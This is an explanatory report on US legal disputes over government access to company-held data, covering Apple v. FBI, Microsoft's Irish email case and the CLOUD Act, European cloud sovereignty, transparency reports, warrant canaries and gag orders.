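On March 21, the day before the scheduled hearing, the government told Pym that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On March 28, it reported that the method had worked and that it no longer needed Apple's help. *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (Pym, 2016) cancelled her original order the next day and dismissed both sides' motions because nothing was left to decide.

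The Brooklyn case ended in much the same way. The government had taken its application to a more senior judge, and Apple (2016) argued in an April brief that the government still had not shown that it needed the company's help. A week later, the Justice Department said that investigators had obtained the passcode, and it withdrew the application.

No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act lets a judge order a company to create software that weakens its own product. Three related questions also remained open: whether harm to customers' trust counts as a burden, whether code written under a court order is compelled speech, and how hard the government must look for another way in before it turns to the manufacturer. Orenstein's opinion is the most detailed answer to several of these questions, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

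Grossman (2016), in *Here's Who Really Lost in the Apple-FBI Showdown*, suggested that the FBI may have backed off because it disliked its chances in court. He also mentioned the ACLU's view that the FBI had never needed Apple and had picked a terrorism case to win public sympathy for a precedent.

### The inspector general's findings

The Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste in the department, examined part of that suspicion. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had begun to worry that she and Comey might have testified inaccurately to Congress about what the bureau could do.

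*A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's inspector general, found that the FBI's statements were accurate when made. The FBI had no way into Farook's phone when Comey testified on February 9 and March 1, 2016, or when the government first went to court. But it had not tried every option. Two units in the same technical division worked on getting into devices, one mainly for criminal evidence and the other mainly for national security. The evidence unit led the effort to unlock Farook's phone. Its chief relied on a senior engineer, who said he had checked with "everybody" but kept no record of whom he had asked and did not ask the division's trusted outside vendors.

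The chief of the national security unit said nobody had asked him to help. He believed a long-standing policy kept his classified tools out of criminal cases. He began calling vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, when a colleague asked whether anyone had a solution. He already knew that one vendor was almost 90% of the way to breaking into that model of phone, and he asked it to put that work first. The vendor came forward on March 16, about five weeks later. Had the FBI asked in December, the vendor might well have finished before the government applied for an order.

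The FBI disputed part of this, telling investigators that the vendor had later claimed to have developed the method on its own and approached the bureau unprompted. The inspector general found that hard to reconcile with the testimony of three FBI managers. Either way, FBI leaders and prosecutors should have known about a nearly finished method before they decided to take Apple to court.

The evidence unit's chief was unhappy that the lawsuit could not continue, and he admitted asking his colleague why he had brought in a vendor. Hess feared that the evidence unit's chief had kept quiet about a solution in order to win a ruling against Apple. Investigators found no sign that anyone had concealed a working method, though they thought he may not have been interested in looking for every possible one. The EFF (2018) took the report as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more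 about a legal precedent than about the phone. The findings are consistent with that suspicion in the case of the evidence unit's chief, but they do not show that Comey or the prosecutors knew of another way in. The chief of the national security unit did look for another way in, and his search ended the case.

### Paid hackers, failed bills and Pensacola

The FBI did not tell Apple how the method worked, so Apple could not use it to fix the flaw. Early rumours named the vendor as Cellebrite, an Israeli company, but in 2021 *The Washington Post* identified it as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in 2017 that the FBI had paid $900,000. Comey said that the method did not work on the iPhone 5s or anything newer, because those models have a separate security processor.

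Congress did not settle the question. In April 2016, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr published a draft bill that would have required companies under a court order to hand over data in readable form or provide the technical help needed to make it readable. Security experts objected that no company could comply and still offer encryption to which only the customer held the key. The White House declined to support the draft, and the senators never formally introduced it. In June 2020, three Republican senators introduced a similar bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which never came to a vote.

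A second attack revived the argument on December 6, 2019, when a Saudi air force trainee, Mohammed Alshamrani, killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and left behind two locked iPhones. Attorney General William Barr said in January 2020 that Apple had given no substantive help. Apple replied that it had begun answering requests within hours and had supplied gigabytes of data, including iCloud backups. Barr meant help with opening the phones, so the two statements are compatible. President Trump complained that Apple refused to unlock criminals' phones even though his administration was helping it on trade. This was more serious pressure than his 2016 call for a boycott, because he now had power over the tariffs that Apple paid.

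The Justice Department did not go back to court for an All Writs Act order. In May 2020, Barr and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, announced that the bureau had got into both phones on its own after about four months and had found contacts between Alshamrani and al-Qaeda. Wray complained about the delay and said the technique would be of limited use on other phones.

Apple continued to hand over readable iCloud backups throughout this period. In the first half of 2019, American authorities obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases, covering about 6,000 accounts, Reuters reported in January 2020. Reuters also reported that Apple had told the FBI it planned to encrypt backups so that it could no longer read them, but had dropped the plan about two years before the report. The FBI had objected to the plan. If that was why Apple dropped it, the objection gained the FBI more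 than its lawsuit had, but Reuters could not establish the reason. One former employee thought Apple wanted to avoid more attacks from officials, while another suggested it feared customers would lock themselves out of their own data.

Apple finally released the feature in December 2022 under the name Advanced Data Protection, and the FBI said it was deeply concerned. Customers have to switch it on. Apple can still read the backups of those who don't, and a court can still order the company to hand them over.

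## Microsoft's emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act, 2013 to 2026

A provider that can read its customers' data normally has to hand it over when officials bring a valid warrant, as Apple did with iCloud backups. In December 2013 Microsoft received a warrant for emails that it could read but stored on a server in Dublin. It refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland. Unlike Yahoo and Lavabit, Microsoft won in a federal appeals court, but its victory lasted less than two years.

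### A drug warrant and a server in Dublin

Magistrate Judge James Francis, in New York, signed the Stored Communications Act warrant on December 4, 2013, after finding probable cause to believe that someone was using an MSN email account for drug trafficking. The warrant covered every email in the account since it opened, along with address books, pictures and payment details. Officials served it at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

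The Second Circuit's 2016 ruling, *Microsoft v. United States*, explains why the emails were in Ireland. Microsoft stored each account near the country the customer named when signing up, because distance slows the service, but it did not check the answer. After moving an account to Dublin, it deleted nearly everything from its American servers, keeping only some technical data, parts of the address book, and basic details such as the customer's name and country. Staff in the United States could still fetch the emails with a database program, without help from anyone in Ireland. The court record did not show the nationality of the customer in this case or where the customer actually lived.

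Microsoft gave investigators the account records it held in the United States and asked Francis to quash the rest of the warrant. He refused, reasoning that such a warrant works like a subpoena because no officer enters the provider's premises and the provider finds and hands over the material itself. A subpoena covers any material its recipient controls, wherever it is stored.

Francis took the subpoena rule from a 1983 case in which the Second Circuit had made a Swiss commodities company, Marc Rich, give a grand jury business records it kept abroad. (On that rule, a company's own files, presumably including an AI developer's model weights, are no safer from a subpoena in a foreign data centre.)

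Francis also worried that if Microsoft won, a criminal could put emails out of a warrant's reach by naming a foreign country at sign-up. American officials would then have to ask that country for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which is slow, and some countries have no such treaty with the United States. Chief Judge Loretta Preska adopted his reasoning after a hearing.

### An agreed contempt finding

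Under the rule from *Ryan*, a company usually has to risk contempt before it can appeal. Microsoft and the prosecutors therefore jointly told Preska that the company had not complied and would not do so while it sought review. In September 2014 she held Microsoft in civil contempt without imposing any penalty.

The Department of Justice's *Motion to Vacate the Judgment of the Court of Appeals* states that the government could seek sanctions only if circumstances in the criminal investigation materially changed, or if Microsoft lost its appeal and still refused. Microsoft could therefore wait as long as the courts took, whereas Yahoo had faced a threatened fine that doubled every week, which made even a short appeal dangerous.

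A modest fine would probably not have changed Microsoft's mind. At Lavabit's rate of $5,000 a day, Microsoft would have owed about $3.4 million by the time it won in July 2016, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The agreement mattered more because it ruled out an escalating fine and kept Microsoft from appearing to defy a judge.

The prosecutors gave up their leverage in one drug investigation. They presumably wanted a binding ruling too, since they used these warrants thousands of times a year. Microsoft had also made itself easy to deal with by handing over everything it held in the United States and contesting only one point.

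### Storage abroad or disclosure at home

That point depended on American courts' presumption that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption exists partly to avoid accidental clashes with other countries' laws. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court had turned it into a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it does not, the judge identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what Congress was chiefly trying to regulate or protect, and asks where the events relevant to that focus take place.

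The government conceded at the hearing that the Stored Communications Act's warrant provisions do not apply abroad. The outcome therefore depended on the provisions' focus and where the conduct relevant to it would occur. Government lawyers said the focus was disclosure, which Microsoft would make in the United States. Microsoft said it was the customer's privacy, which the company would invade in Ireland.

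On July 14, 2016, the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney's majority opinion relied heavily on the word "warrant". An American warrant traditionally authorises a search of a particular place within American territory, and Carney saw no sign that Congress had meant something else by the word in 1986. She also concluded from the Act's structure that Congress's main concern was privacy. The Act begins by forbidding outsiders to break into stored messages and providers to divulge them, and it treats disclosure to the government as an exception.

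The court still had to decide where the invasion of privacy would happen. Carney concluded that it would happen where Microsoft, acting as the government's agent, accessed the emails, which she took to be the Dublin data centre. In her view, the Marc Rich case did not help the government because that company had to produce its own business records, whereas Microsoft was storing a customer's emails. The court quashed the warrant for the emails in Ireland and cancelled the contempt finding.

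Carney's account of access is the weakest part of the opinion. An employee in Redmond would fetch the emails, and it is not obvious that the access would happen in Ireland. Judge Gerard Lynch, who agreed with the result, wrote that privacy "is an abstract concept with no obvious territorial locus". The government had already met the Act's strictest privacy standard by showing a judge probable cause, as Lynch also pointed out, and an identical warrant for emails on an American server would have been unremarkable.

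### Four votes to four

The government asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case. Three of its eleven active judges recused themselves and the other eight split evenly on January 24, 2017, so the ruling stood. The opinions in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) contain the best arguments on both sides.

Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, thought it was misguided to look for the data's location. He noted that Microsoft needed only to "touch some keys in Redmond, Washington" to retrieve it. He wrote that if he could read his email on his phone, then in an important sense it was in his pocket, wherever the provider kept its servers. He compared placing the data in Ireland to thinking of Santa Claus as a resident of the North Pole.

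Carney answered with a hypothetical in which an Irish citizen opens an account in Ireland with an Irish provider that stores the emails there but has a branch office in the United States. Disclosure would break Irish law, and American officials could ask Ireland for help under a treaty. On the dissenters' theory, a warrant served on the branch office would still count as a purely domestic use of American law. The same would be true of almost every such warrant, because the American government nearly always receives the material in the United States.

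The two tests give different answers in most of the hard cases:

| Emails sought | If the place of storage decides | If the place of disclosure decides |
|---|---|---|
| An American's, stored in Dublin because the customer claimed to live in Ireland | Out of reach | Within reach |
| An Irish citizen's, stored in Ireland by an Irish provider with an American branch | Out of reach | Within reach |
| An Irish citizen's, stored in the United States | Within reach | Within reach |
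| Split into pieces that move between countries | Depends on where the pieces are | Within reach |

The ruling created a practical problem. Judge José Cabranes wrote in dissent that many providers split one customer's data among several data centres and moved it constantly, and that some could not tell where a given file was. Google alone had received 3,716 warrants covering 9,412 accounts in the second half of 2015. Cabranes said that major providers had already cut back their cooperation because of the ruling. Judges in other parts of the country did not have to follow the ruling, and in February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to produce emails it stored abroad.

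Carney noted that a provider may hand over messages voluntarily in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Cabranes scorned this reliance on companies' good faith, supposing that she must consider Microsoft "an atypically unpatriotic service provider" and expect better of the others.

Neither test works well. A test based on where emails are stored makes the outcome depend on a customer's selection that nobody verifies, while one based on where they are disclosed leaves the presumption against applying American law overseas with almost no effect. Carney herself called the Act overdue for revision and said a modern law might consider the customer's nationality and home. Jacobs also wanted Congress to act, chiefly because foreign governments might claim the same power over Americans' emails through American companies' local offices.

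### Congress changes the law

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal in October 2017 and heard argument on February 27, 2018. On March 23, before the justices ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a large spending bill, and President Trump signed it the same day.

The Act requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "located within or outside of the United States". Control is the broadest of the three terms. A Microsoft subsidiary ran the Dublin data centre, but Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its American offices and had never denied that it controlled them. The Act did not lower the standard of proof, so officials who needed a warrant for the contents of a message before 2018 still need one. It also did not oblige providers to decrypt messages when only the customer holds the key.

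The Act also created a procedure for providers to object that disclosing a foreigner's messages risks breaking foreign law. Lawyers call it a comity procedure, comity being the respect one country's courts show for another's laws. The judge weighs both countries' interests, the customer's connections to the United States, the importance of the evidence and other ways of getting it.

The procedure applies only if the other country has signed a data agreement with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object. No country had signed one by March 2018. Britain signed the first in 2019 and Australia the second in 2021. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Ireland had no agreement, so Microsoft could not have used the procedure for emails stored there. A provider in that position can still ask a judge to apply an older, judge-made form of comity, which the Act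 left unchanged, but the judge may give foreign law little weight.

The agreements also help foreign police. Under the British agreement, for example, investigators can send an order for a suspect's messages directly to an American provider instead of asking the Department of Justice to obtain them. The order must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or people in the United States. The attorney general must certify that a partner country's law protects privacy and civil liberties well enough, and Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement.

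Microsoft would not concede that the new law applied to the old warrant, so on March 30, 2018, the government obtained a new warrant for the same information. According to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), this left the parties with nothing to dispute. In April the justices dismissed the case as moot and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment, so Carney's ruling no longer binds any court. The government had asked the justices to vacate the judgment because it feared that other judges would follow her reasoning in later cases about privacy and the overseas reach of American law.

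### A cheap refusal

Microsoft paid lawyers' fees but no fines during the four-year fight. Apple, Amazon, AT&T, Cisco, eBay, Hewlett-Packard, Salesforce and Verizon filed or joined briefs supporting it in the Second Circuit, as did the US Chamber of Commerce, the ACLU and the EFF. Apple's brief came from Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo in its secret challenge in 2008. Many of these companies also stored foreign customers' data, so they had the same reason to want a limit on American warrants.

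Ireland, Britain and the European Commission each filed a Supreme Court brief in support of neither party. Ireland had earlier told the Second Circuit that it would consider a treaty request for the emails as quickly as possible, which weakened the argument that investigators had no other way to get them.

Vermont and a group of other states backed the government, and Cabranes accused his colleagues of endangering public safety, but the political reaction was much weaker than the campaign against Apple in 2016. The suspect was an anonymous email user in a drug case, no grieving families appeared in the news, and the legal question was hard to explain in a campaign speech.

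Microsoft also stopped opposing the government on the main point before the Supreme Court could rule against it. In February 2018, three weeks before the argument there, it joined Apple, Facebook, Google and Oath, which then owned Yahoo, in a letter to senators supporting the CLOUD Act. The bill would end Microsoft's case, but the company had said for years that Congress should rewrite the 1986 law. The bill would also give Microsoft a single national rule, a procedure for some conflicts with foreign law, and a way for foreign police to seek data without forcing it to break American law, none of which a defeat in the Supreme Court would have brought. The ACLU and the EFF, which had supported Microsoft in court, opposed the bill, partly because it would let foreign police obtain messages from American companies without an American judge's approval.

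Microsoft's victory rested on a reading of a statute, so Congress could undo it by amending the statute. Carney had noted in 2017 that her ruling did not rest on the Fourth Amendment, and that she saw no suggestion that Congress lacked the power to extend these warrants abroad. Judge Orenstein had drawn his conclusion in the Brooklyn iPhone case from Congress's failure to act, but in Microsoft's case Congress amended the statute within a month of the Supreme Court argument. A constitutional ruling would have been harder to undo, but Microsoft had no strong constitutional objection to a warrant based on probable cause.

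### What Microsoft could promise in Paris

Microsoft had gone to court to limit US authorities' access to data stored abroad, but its foreign customers still faced the risk of such access. By 2014 the company had more than 100 data centres in 40 countries and served over 20 million businesses. Many of these businesses had assumed that data stored locally was subject mainly to local law.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing and digital sovereignty questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's explicit agreement, PPC Land reported. The question concerned data that Microsoft handled through UGAP, a central purchasing body that serves schools and town halls, according to Heise's *Not sovereign*.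 Carniaux said no, according to the English version of his reply in All About Industries, but added that no such transfer had yet happened.

The answer was legally unavoidable, because Microsoft has to comply if an American court upholds a demand for data it controls. ActuIA took its heading from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* noted that Microsoft's representatives also repeated its promise to challenge American demands for European data. The Irish case makes that promise credible, since Microsoft spent more than four years fighting over one account. But the CLOUD Act has removed the argument it used then, and the promise is worth less to customers when Microsoft is likely to lose.

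### The prosecutor's email

Another dispute that year raised the possibility that the American government could cut off a customer's service. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions barred Americans from providing services to Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

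Microsoft did not deny that Khan had been disconnected, but its president, Brad Smith, said that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. The company said it had been in contact with the court throughout. It is unclear who switched off the account and whether Microsoft had insisted on it. Later accounts often do not clearly distinguish Khan's disconnection from a loss of service to the whole court. IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, relays a remark by an executive at the German supplier T-Systems that the court had once lost access to Microsoft services. T-Systems competes for customers who are worried about losing access in this way.

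Nobody had demanded access to Khan's messages, but the incident still mattered to European customers because the usual protections did not apply. Encryption keeps a provider from reading emails but not from withholding them. In late 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. If trust is judged by what customers do, the decision is strong evidence that Microsoft had lost it, although few other customers face American sanctions.

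### European customers look elsewhere

Other public bodies have begun writing sovereignty requirements into their contracts. IT之家 reported that in April 2026 the European Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups, led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium, StackIT of Germany and Scaleway of France. The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT the same month. The Danish state railway, Swiss federal agencies and German public broadcasters have issued tenders meant to reduce their dependence on a single supplier or a foreign legal system.

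The sums are still small. The Commission's award is at most €30 million a year, roughly Microsoft's hourly revenue. It also includes some American technology, because one participant, S3NS, is a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales. S3NS holds SecNumCloud, a French security certification for sensitive data.

Legislation that the Commission proposed on June 3, 2026, could have a larger effect. The Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of sovereignty for public contracts. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argued that American providers could not legally meet its standards for sensitive government work while the CLOUD Act applied to them. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were also pressing in November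 for less dependence on foreign cloud companies.

The CLOUD Act is only one cause of this shift. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) also lists Trump's return to office, American restrictions on some technologies, and cloud outages. But in a cable of November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that foreign governments increasingly cited the law to justify policies that "disadvantage or exclude U.S. technology providers". EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* reports that he ordered diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments by December 19. Their talking points included companies' right to challenge a demand in court.

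Most customers have stayed so far. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share has stalled at about 15%, according to EUalive. Moving is slow and expensive, so customers may have stayed without being content. The figures suggest that distrust has changed what governments ask for in new contracts much more than where existing data is stored.

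Microsoft responded in October 2026 with a service in which European partners oversee its engineers' access to customers' systems, and with AI and programming tools that run on a customer's own hardware, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reported that customers also got more control over their encryption keys and support for systems with no outside connection.

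These measures offer different degrees of protection against an American warrant. A European partner who watches the engineers may notice a disclosure, but Microsoft would probably still control the data and have to produce it. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, Microsoft can produce only encrypted data. If the customer runs the software on its own disconnected machines, Microsoft has nothing to produce, but the customer must then do much of the work it was paying a cloud company to do.

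## What companies may reveal about secret demands: transparency reports and warrant canaries, 2010 to 2026

A customer in Paris cannot easily check Microsoft's promise to challenge American demands. The customer would need to know how many demands the company receives and how often it gives in, but gag orders often forbid Microsoft to discuss them. Companies partly get around this by publishing transparency reports, which regularly count government demands and the company's responses. Some also publish a warrant canary, a statement that the company has received no secret order, and take it down if one arrives.

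### What a transparency report counts

Google began publishing counts of government demands in 2010, Twitter in 2012 and Microsoft in 2013. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* now comes out twice a year.

Companies start counting when a demand arrives. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, for example, directs officials to an online portal called Kodex. Staff typically log each demand's type, how many accounts it covers, and whether the company handed anything over. Every six months they add up the entries, remove the national security demands, which follow separate rules, and publish the rest.

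For July to December 2025, OpenAI reported 224 requests for account details such as names and payment records. It disclosed data in response to 146, covering 307 accounts. The other 78 were not necessarily refusals. OpenAI's lawyers may have rejected a faulty subpoena, but an agency may also have withdrawn its request or asked about an account that did not exist. OpenAI may also have successfully refused part of some of the 146 requests, for example by negotiating a broad demand down to a single name.

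Transparency reports also leave out some of the ways outsiders seek or get user data. OpenAI (2026) handles subpoenas from private litigants through a separate process. Companies also cannot count the conversations that police read on a suspect's own phone or the data that agencies buy from brokers.

### The permitted bands

American companies may publish exact figures for criminal demands but not for national security letters or foreign intelligence orders. In the summer of 2013, just after the Snowden disclosures, the government offered them two choices. A company could publish a single total for criminal and secret demands, in bands of 1,000, which would hide a few intelligence orders among thousands of police requests. Or it could publish exact criminal figures and a band for national security letters, but leave out foreign intelligence orders.

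Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to disclose more about the secret demands they received. They dropped their cases on January 27, 2014, in exchange for the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014). The terms let a company report the number of demands of each kind in bands of 1,000, or the total in bands of 250. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote both options into law and added two more. FindLaw reproduces the law's current text.

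| Width of band | What the company counts | How often | Age of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, orders for content and orders for other records, separately | Twice a year | Letters: the last 180 days. Orders: at least 180 days old |
| 500 | The same, with less detail on orders for other records | Twice a year | The same |
| 250 | Everything combined | Twice a year | The last 180 days |
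| 100 | Everything combined | Once a year | At least a year old |

Under each option, the company also reports how many "customer selectors" the demands targeted, using the same bands. A selector is a term, such as an email address, that identifies an account.

Suppose a company chooses to report in bands of 500 and publishes the line "National security letters received: 0–499". It may have received any number from none to 499. If the number rises from three to 400 in the next half-year, the line stays the same. If it rises from 499 to 500, the line changes to "500–999", and readers may think demands have doubled.

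The lowest reporting band always starts at zero, so a company that has received one kind of secret order cannot say that it has received none of another kind. The EFF noted that neither of the 2014 options let a provider say it had received zero national security letters.

Under the two wider bands, a company must leave the first foreign intelligence order for a new product out of its published figures until 540 days after receiving it. Those figures can therefore be accurate and still omit the order its customers would most want to know about. The 2014 terms had set a delay of two years for what the government called a "New Capability Order".

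Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the director of national intelligence to report each April how many national security letters the government issued in the previous year. The government does not let companies such as Google publish exactly how many of those letters they received.

### Twitter's suit over exact figures

Twitter wanted to publish more than the bands allowed. On April 1, 2014, it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013 and asked which parts were classified. The draft gave exact numbers, including any zeros, and used ranges of 100 and 25 that began at one. The FBI answered in September that Twitter could not publish the figures, though the company could tell users that surveillance affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them. Twitter sued the following month.

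The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in San Francisco, ruled against Twitter in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* in March 2023. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law, which required the government to show that restricting Twitter's speech served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Governments often fail this test, but the judges found that national security was a compelling interest and that the FBI had examined Twitter's report closely enough.

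Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, made the main argument. He said exact figures would show terrorists and foreign spies which services the government was watching, and changes over time would show when it started watching a new one. He argued that if Twitter published its numbers, other companies would follow, and an adversary could compare them and pick the safest service.

Tabb's argument is strongest for a small service, where a true zero would be useful to a spy. It is weaker for Twitter, because few terrorists can have assumed that the FBI ignored such a well-known website. The figures were also nine years old by the time of the ruling. The trial judge still accepted that publishing them could cause serious harm, relying on classified declarations that Twitter's lawyers never saw. Twitter's lead lawyer, Lee Rubin, had passed a background investigation, but the government said that he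 had no "need to know". Yahoo's lawyers had faced the same restriction in 2008.

The appeals judges said their conclusion depended mainly on the classified material, so the decision is hard for an outsider to evaluate. The EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called it "a new low in judicial deference". Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought Tabb's public declaration was enough to justify it.

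Twitter also argued that the government should have to go to court to silence a company, instead of waiting for the company to sue. The Second Circuit had accepted a similar argument about national security letters in 2008. The Ninth Circuit rejected Twitter's argument because the company had learned the information from the government. The rule Twitter wanted came from film censorship cases, and the court thought the restriction was closer to grand jury secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

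### How a warrant canary works

A warrant canary is meant to reveal that a company has gone from receiving no secret orders to receiving at least one, a change that the reporting bands hide. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. After Congress widened the FBI's powers in 2001, some American librarians put up signs saying that the FBI had not been there and inviting visitors to watch for the signs' removal. The backup company rsync.net began publishing an online version in 2006.

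A carefully designed canary works as follows.

1. The company writes a dated statement listing the kinds of secret order it has never received.
2. It adds something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's headlines, to prove that it did not prepare the statement in advance.
3. An employee signs the file with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder signed this exact text.
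4. The company publishes the file and says when the next one is due, perhaps in a week or three months.
5. If a secret order arrives, the company lets the due date pass without publishing a new statement.

The signature shows who issued the statement but not whether it is true. The employee who signs may know nothing about an order that went to a colleague, and someone who seizes the signing key can keep issuing signed statements.

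Many companies have used a simpler version, a sentence in their transparency report that they delete when it stops being true. In either form, a canary can signal only the first order. After that, the company has nothing left to remove, so customers cannot tell how many more orders it receives.

### Can a court order a company to lie?

Supporters of canaries argue that the government can forbid a company to speak but cannot compel it to lie. Courts have upheld gag orders on national security letters, so the dispute is about compelled speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. Governments can make businesses publish information, such as food ingredients, but that information is supposed to be true. A company that knowingly renewed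 a false canary might also break consumer protection law by deceiving its customers.

The government could reply that it doesn't need to compel anything. The law on national security letters forbids a recipient to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought records, and people can disclose things without words. If a company announces in January that silence in April will mean an order has come, its silence is a prearranged signal, and a judge could punish the company for sending it. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, rejected canaries for roughly this reason. He said the lawyers he had spoken to expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order.

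I would expect the design of the canary to matter in court.

To keep an undated warrant canary online, a judge would only have to order the company not to change the page. A dated canary would require the company to write and sign a new false statement each time one was due, which is much closer to the compelled speech that the Supreme Court has forbidden.

No published American decision has settled the question. The closest is the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Twitter, which helps the government's case. The judges accepted that foreign adversaries could exploit the news that a company had received its first order of a particular kind, which is what a canary is meant to reveal. But Twitter sought to publish true figures, so the court did not have to consider whether the government could demand false ones. The reporting bands also apply only to companies already under a gag, so a company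 that has never received a secret order can say so.

In Australia, it has been a crime since 2015 to disclose whether or not a warrant for a journalist's communications records exists.

### Canaries that disappeared

In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received a national security letter, a foreign intelligence order or any other classified request for user information. Its next report, published on March 31, 2016, did not include that statement. When users asked about the omission, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied, "I've been advised not to say anything one way or the other."

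Most readers concluded that Reddit had received a secret order, and they were probably right. But the order could have been a single letter about one user's account details or something much broader. Reddit's lawyers could also have decided that the statement was too risky to keep.

Apple's canary was even harder to interpret. In November 2013 the company said it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Its reports the following year omitted that statement. By then Apple was using the new reporting bands, which did not let a company single out that provision, so it may have dropped the statement for that reason alone.

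Riseup, a small email provider for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016, and many users feared that the government was spying on political groups. In February 2017, Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with gag orders, one concerning an extortion ring that threatened to knock websites offline and the other a ransomware operation. It had complied after running out of legal options. The canary had correctly signalled a secret order, but its wording was so broad that users could not distinguish an ordinary criminal case from political surveillance. Riseup then narrowed the wording.

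The EFF and several partners started the website Canary Watch in 2015 to track warrant canaries. It grew from 11 canaries to about 70, but they ended the project in May 2016. Companies used no common format, so volunteers had to check many canaries by hand. Some companies renewed late, changed their wording, or took a canary down and later put it back. Others closed their websites.

Such lapses can outnumber real warnings. Suppose that 100 companies each renew a canary every three months. If each quarter 2% forget or drop it for reasons unrelated to an order, and 0.5% receive their first secret order, there would be an average of two false alarms and 0.5 real warnings per quarter. Only one missing canary in five would then mean that an order had arrived.

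### Gag orders with no end date

In April 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department in Seattle over the part of the Stored Communications Act that lets a judge bar a provider from disclosing a demand for as long as the judge thinks appropriate. Microsoft said it had received 2,576 demands with gag orders over the previous 18 months, and 1,752 of those orders had no end date. Customers might never learn that their files on Microsoft's servers had been searched, though people usually find out when police search their filing cabinets.

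In February 2017, Judge James Robart allowed Microsoft to argue that the gag orders violated its own freedom of speech. He dismissed its claim that secret searches violated customers' Fourth Amendment rights, because those rights belonged to the customers. This left the claim to customers who did not know about the searches because of the gag orders. In 2008, Yahoo had won the right to make that kind of argument for its customers in the surveillance court.

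The Justice Department changed its policy before the judge could rule on the rest of Microsoft's suit. On October 19, 2017, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein told prosecutors to justify each gag order on the facts of the case and, barring exceptional circumstances, to request orders lasting no more than a year. Microsoft dropped its suit within days, having won most of what it wanted without a fine or a public fight with politicians. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it at any time. The House passed a bill to put tighter limits into law in 2022 and again in 2023, but the Senate did not pass it.

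### Three days that cost $350,000

Twitter, which became X in 2023, was fined for refusing to hand over data while it challenged a gag order. In January 2023, Special Counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account, along with a 180-day gag order, as part of his investigation into interference with the transfer of power after the 2020 election.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2023), prosecutors could not deliver the warrant to Twitter on January 17 because the company's website for legal requests was down. They succeeded two days later, but on January 25 Twitter's lawyer told them she had heard nothing about a warrant. Twitter missed the January 27 deadline, and on February 1 it said it would produce nothing until a judge had ruled on the gag order.

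Twitter wanted to tell Trump about the warrant before handing over the data, so that he could claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. It did not dispute the warrant itself.

Judge Beryl Howell found Twitter in contempt on February 7. Twitter's lawyer said it could comply by 5 p.m. that day. Howell ordered that if it missed that deadline, it would pay the fine the government had proposed, $50,000 a day, doubling daily. Twitter finished producing the data at 8:06 p.m. on February 9, 51 hours late. Howell counted this as three days and fined Twitter $350,000 ($50,000, then $100,000, then $200,000).

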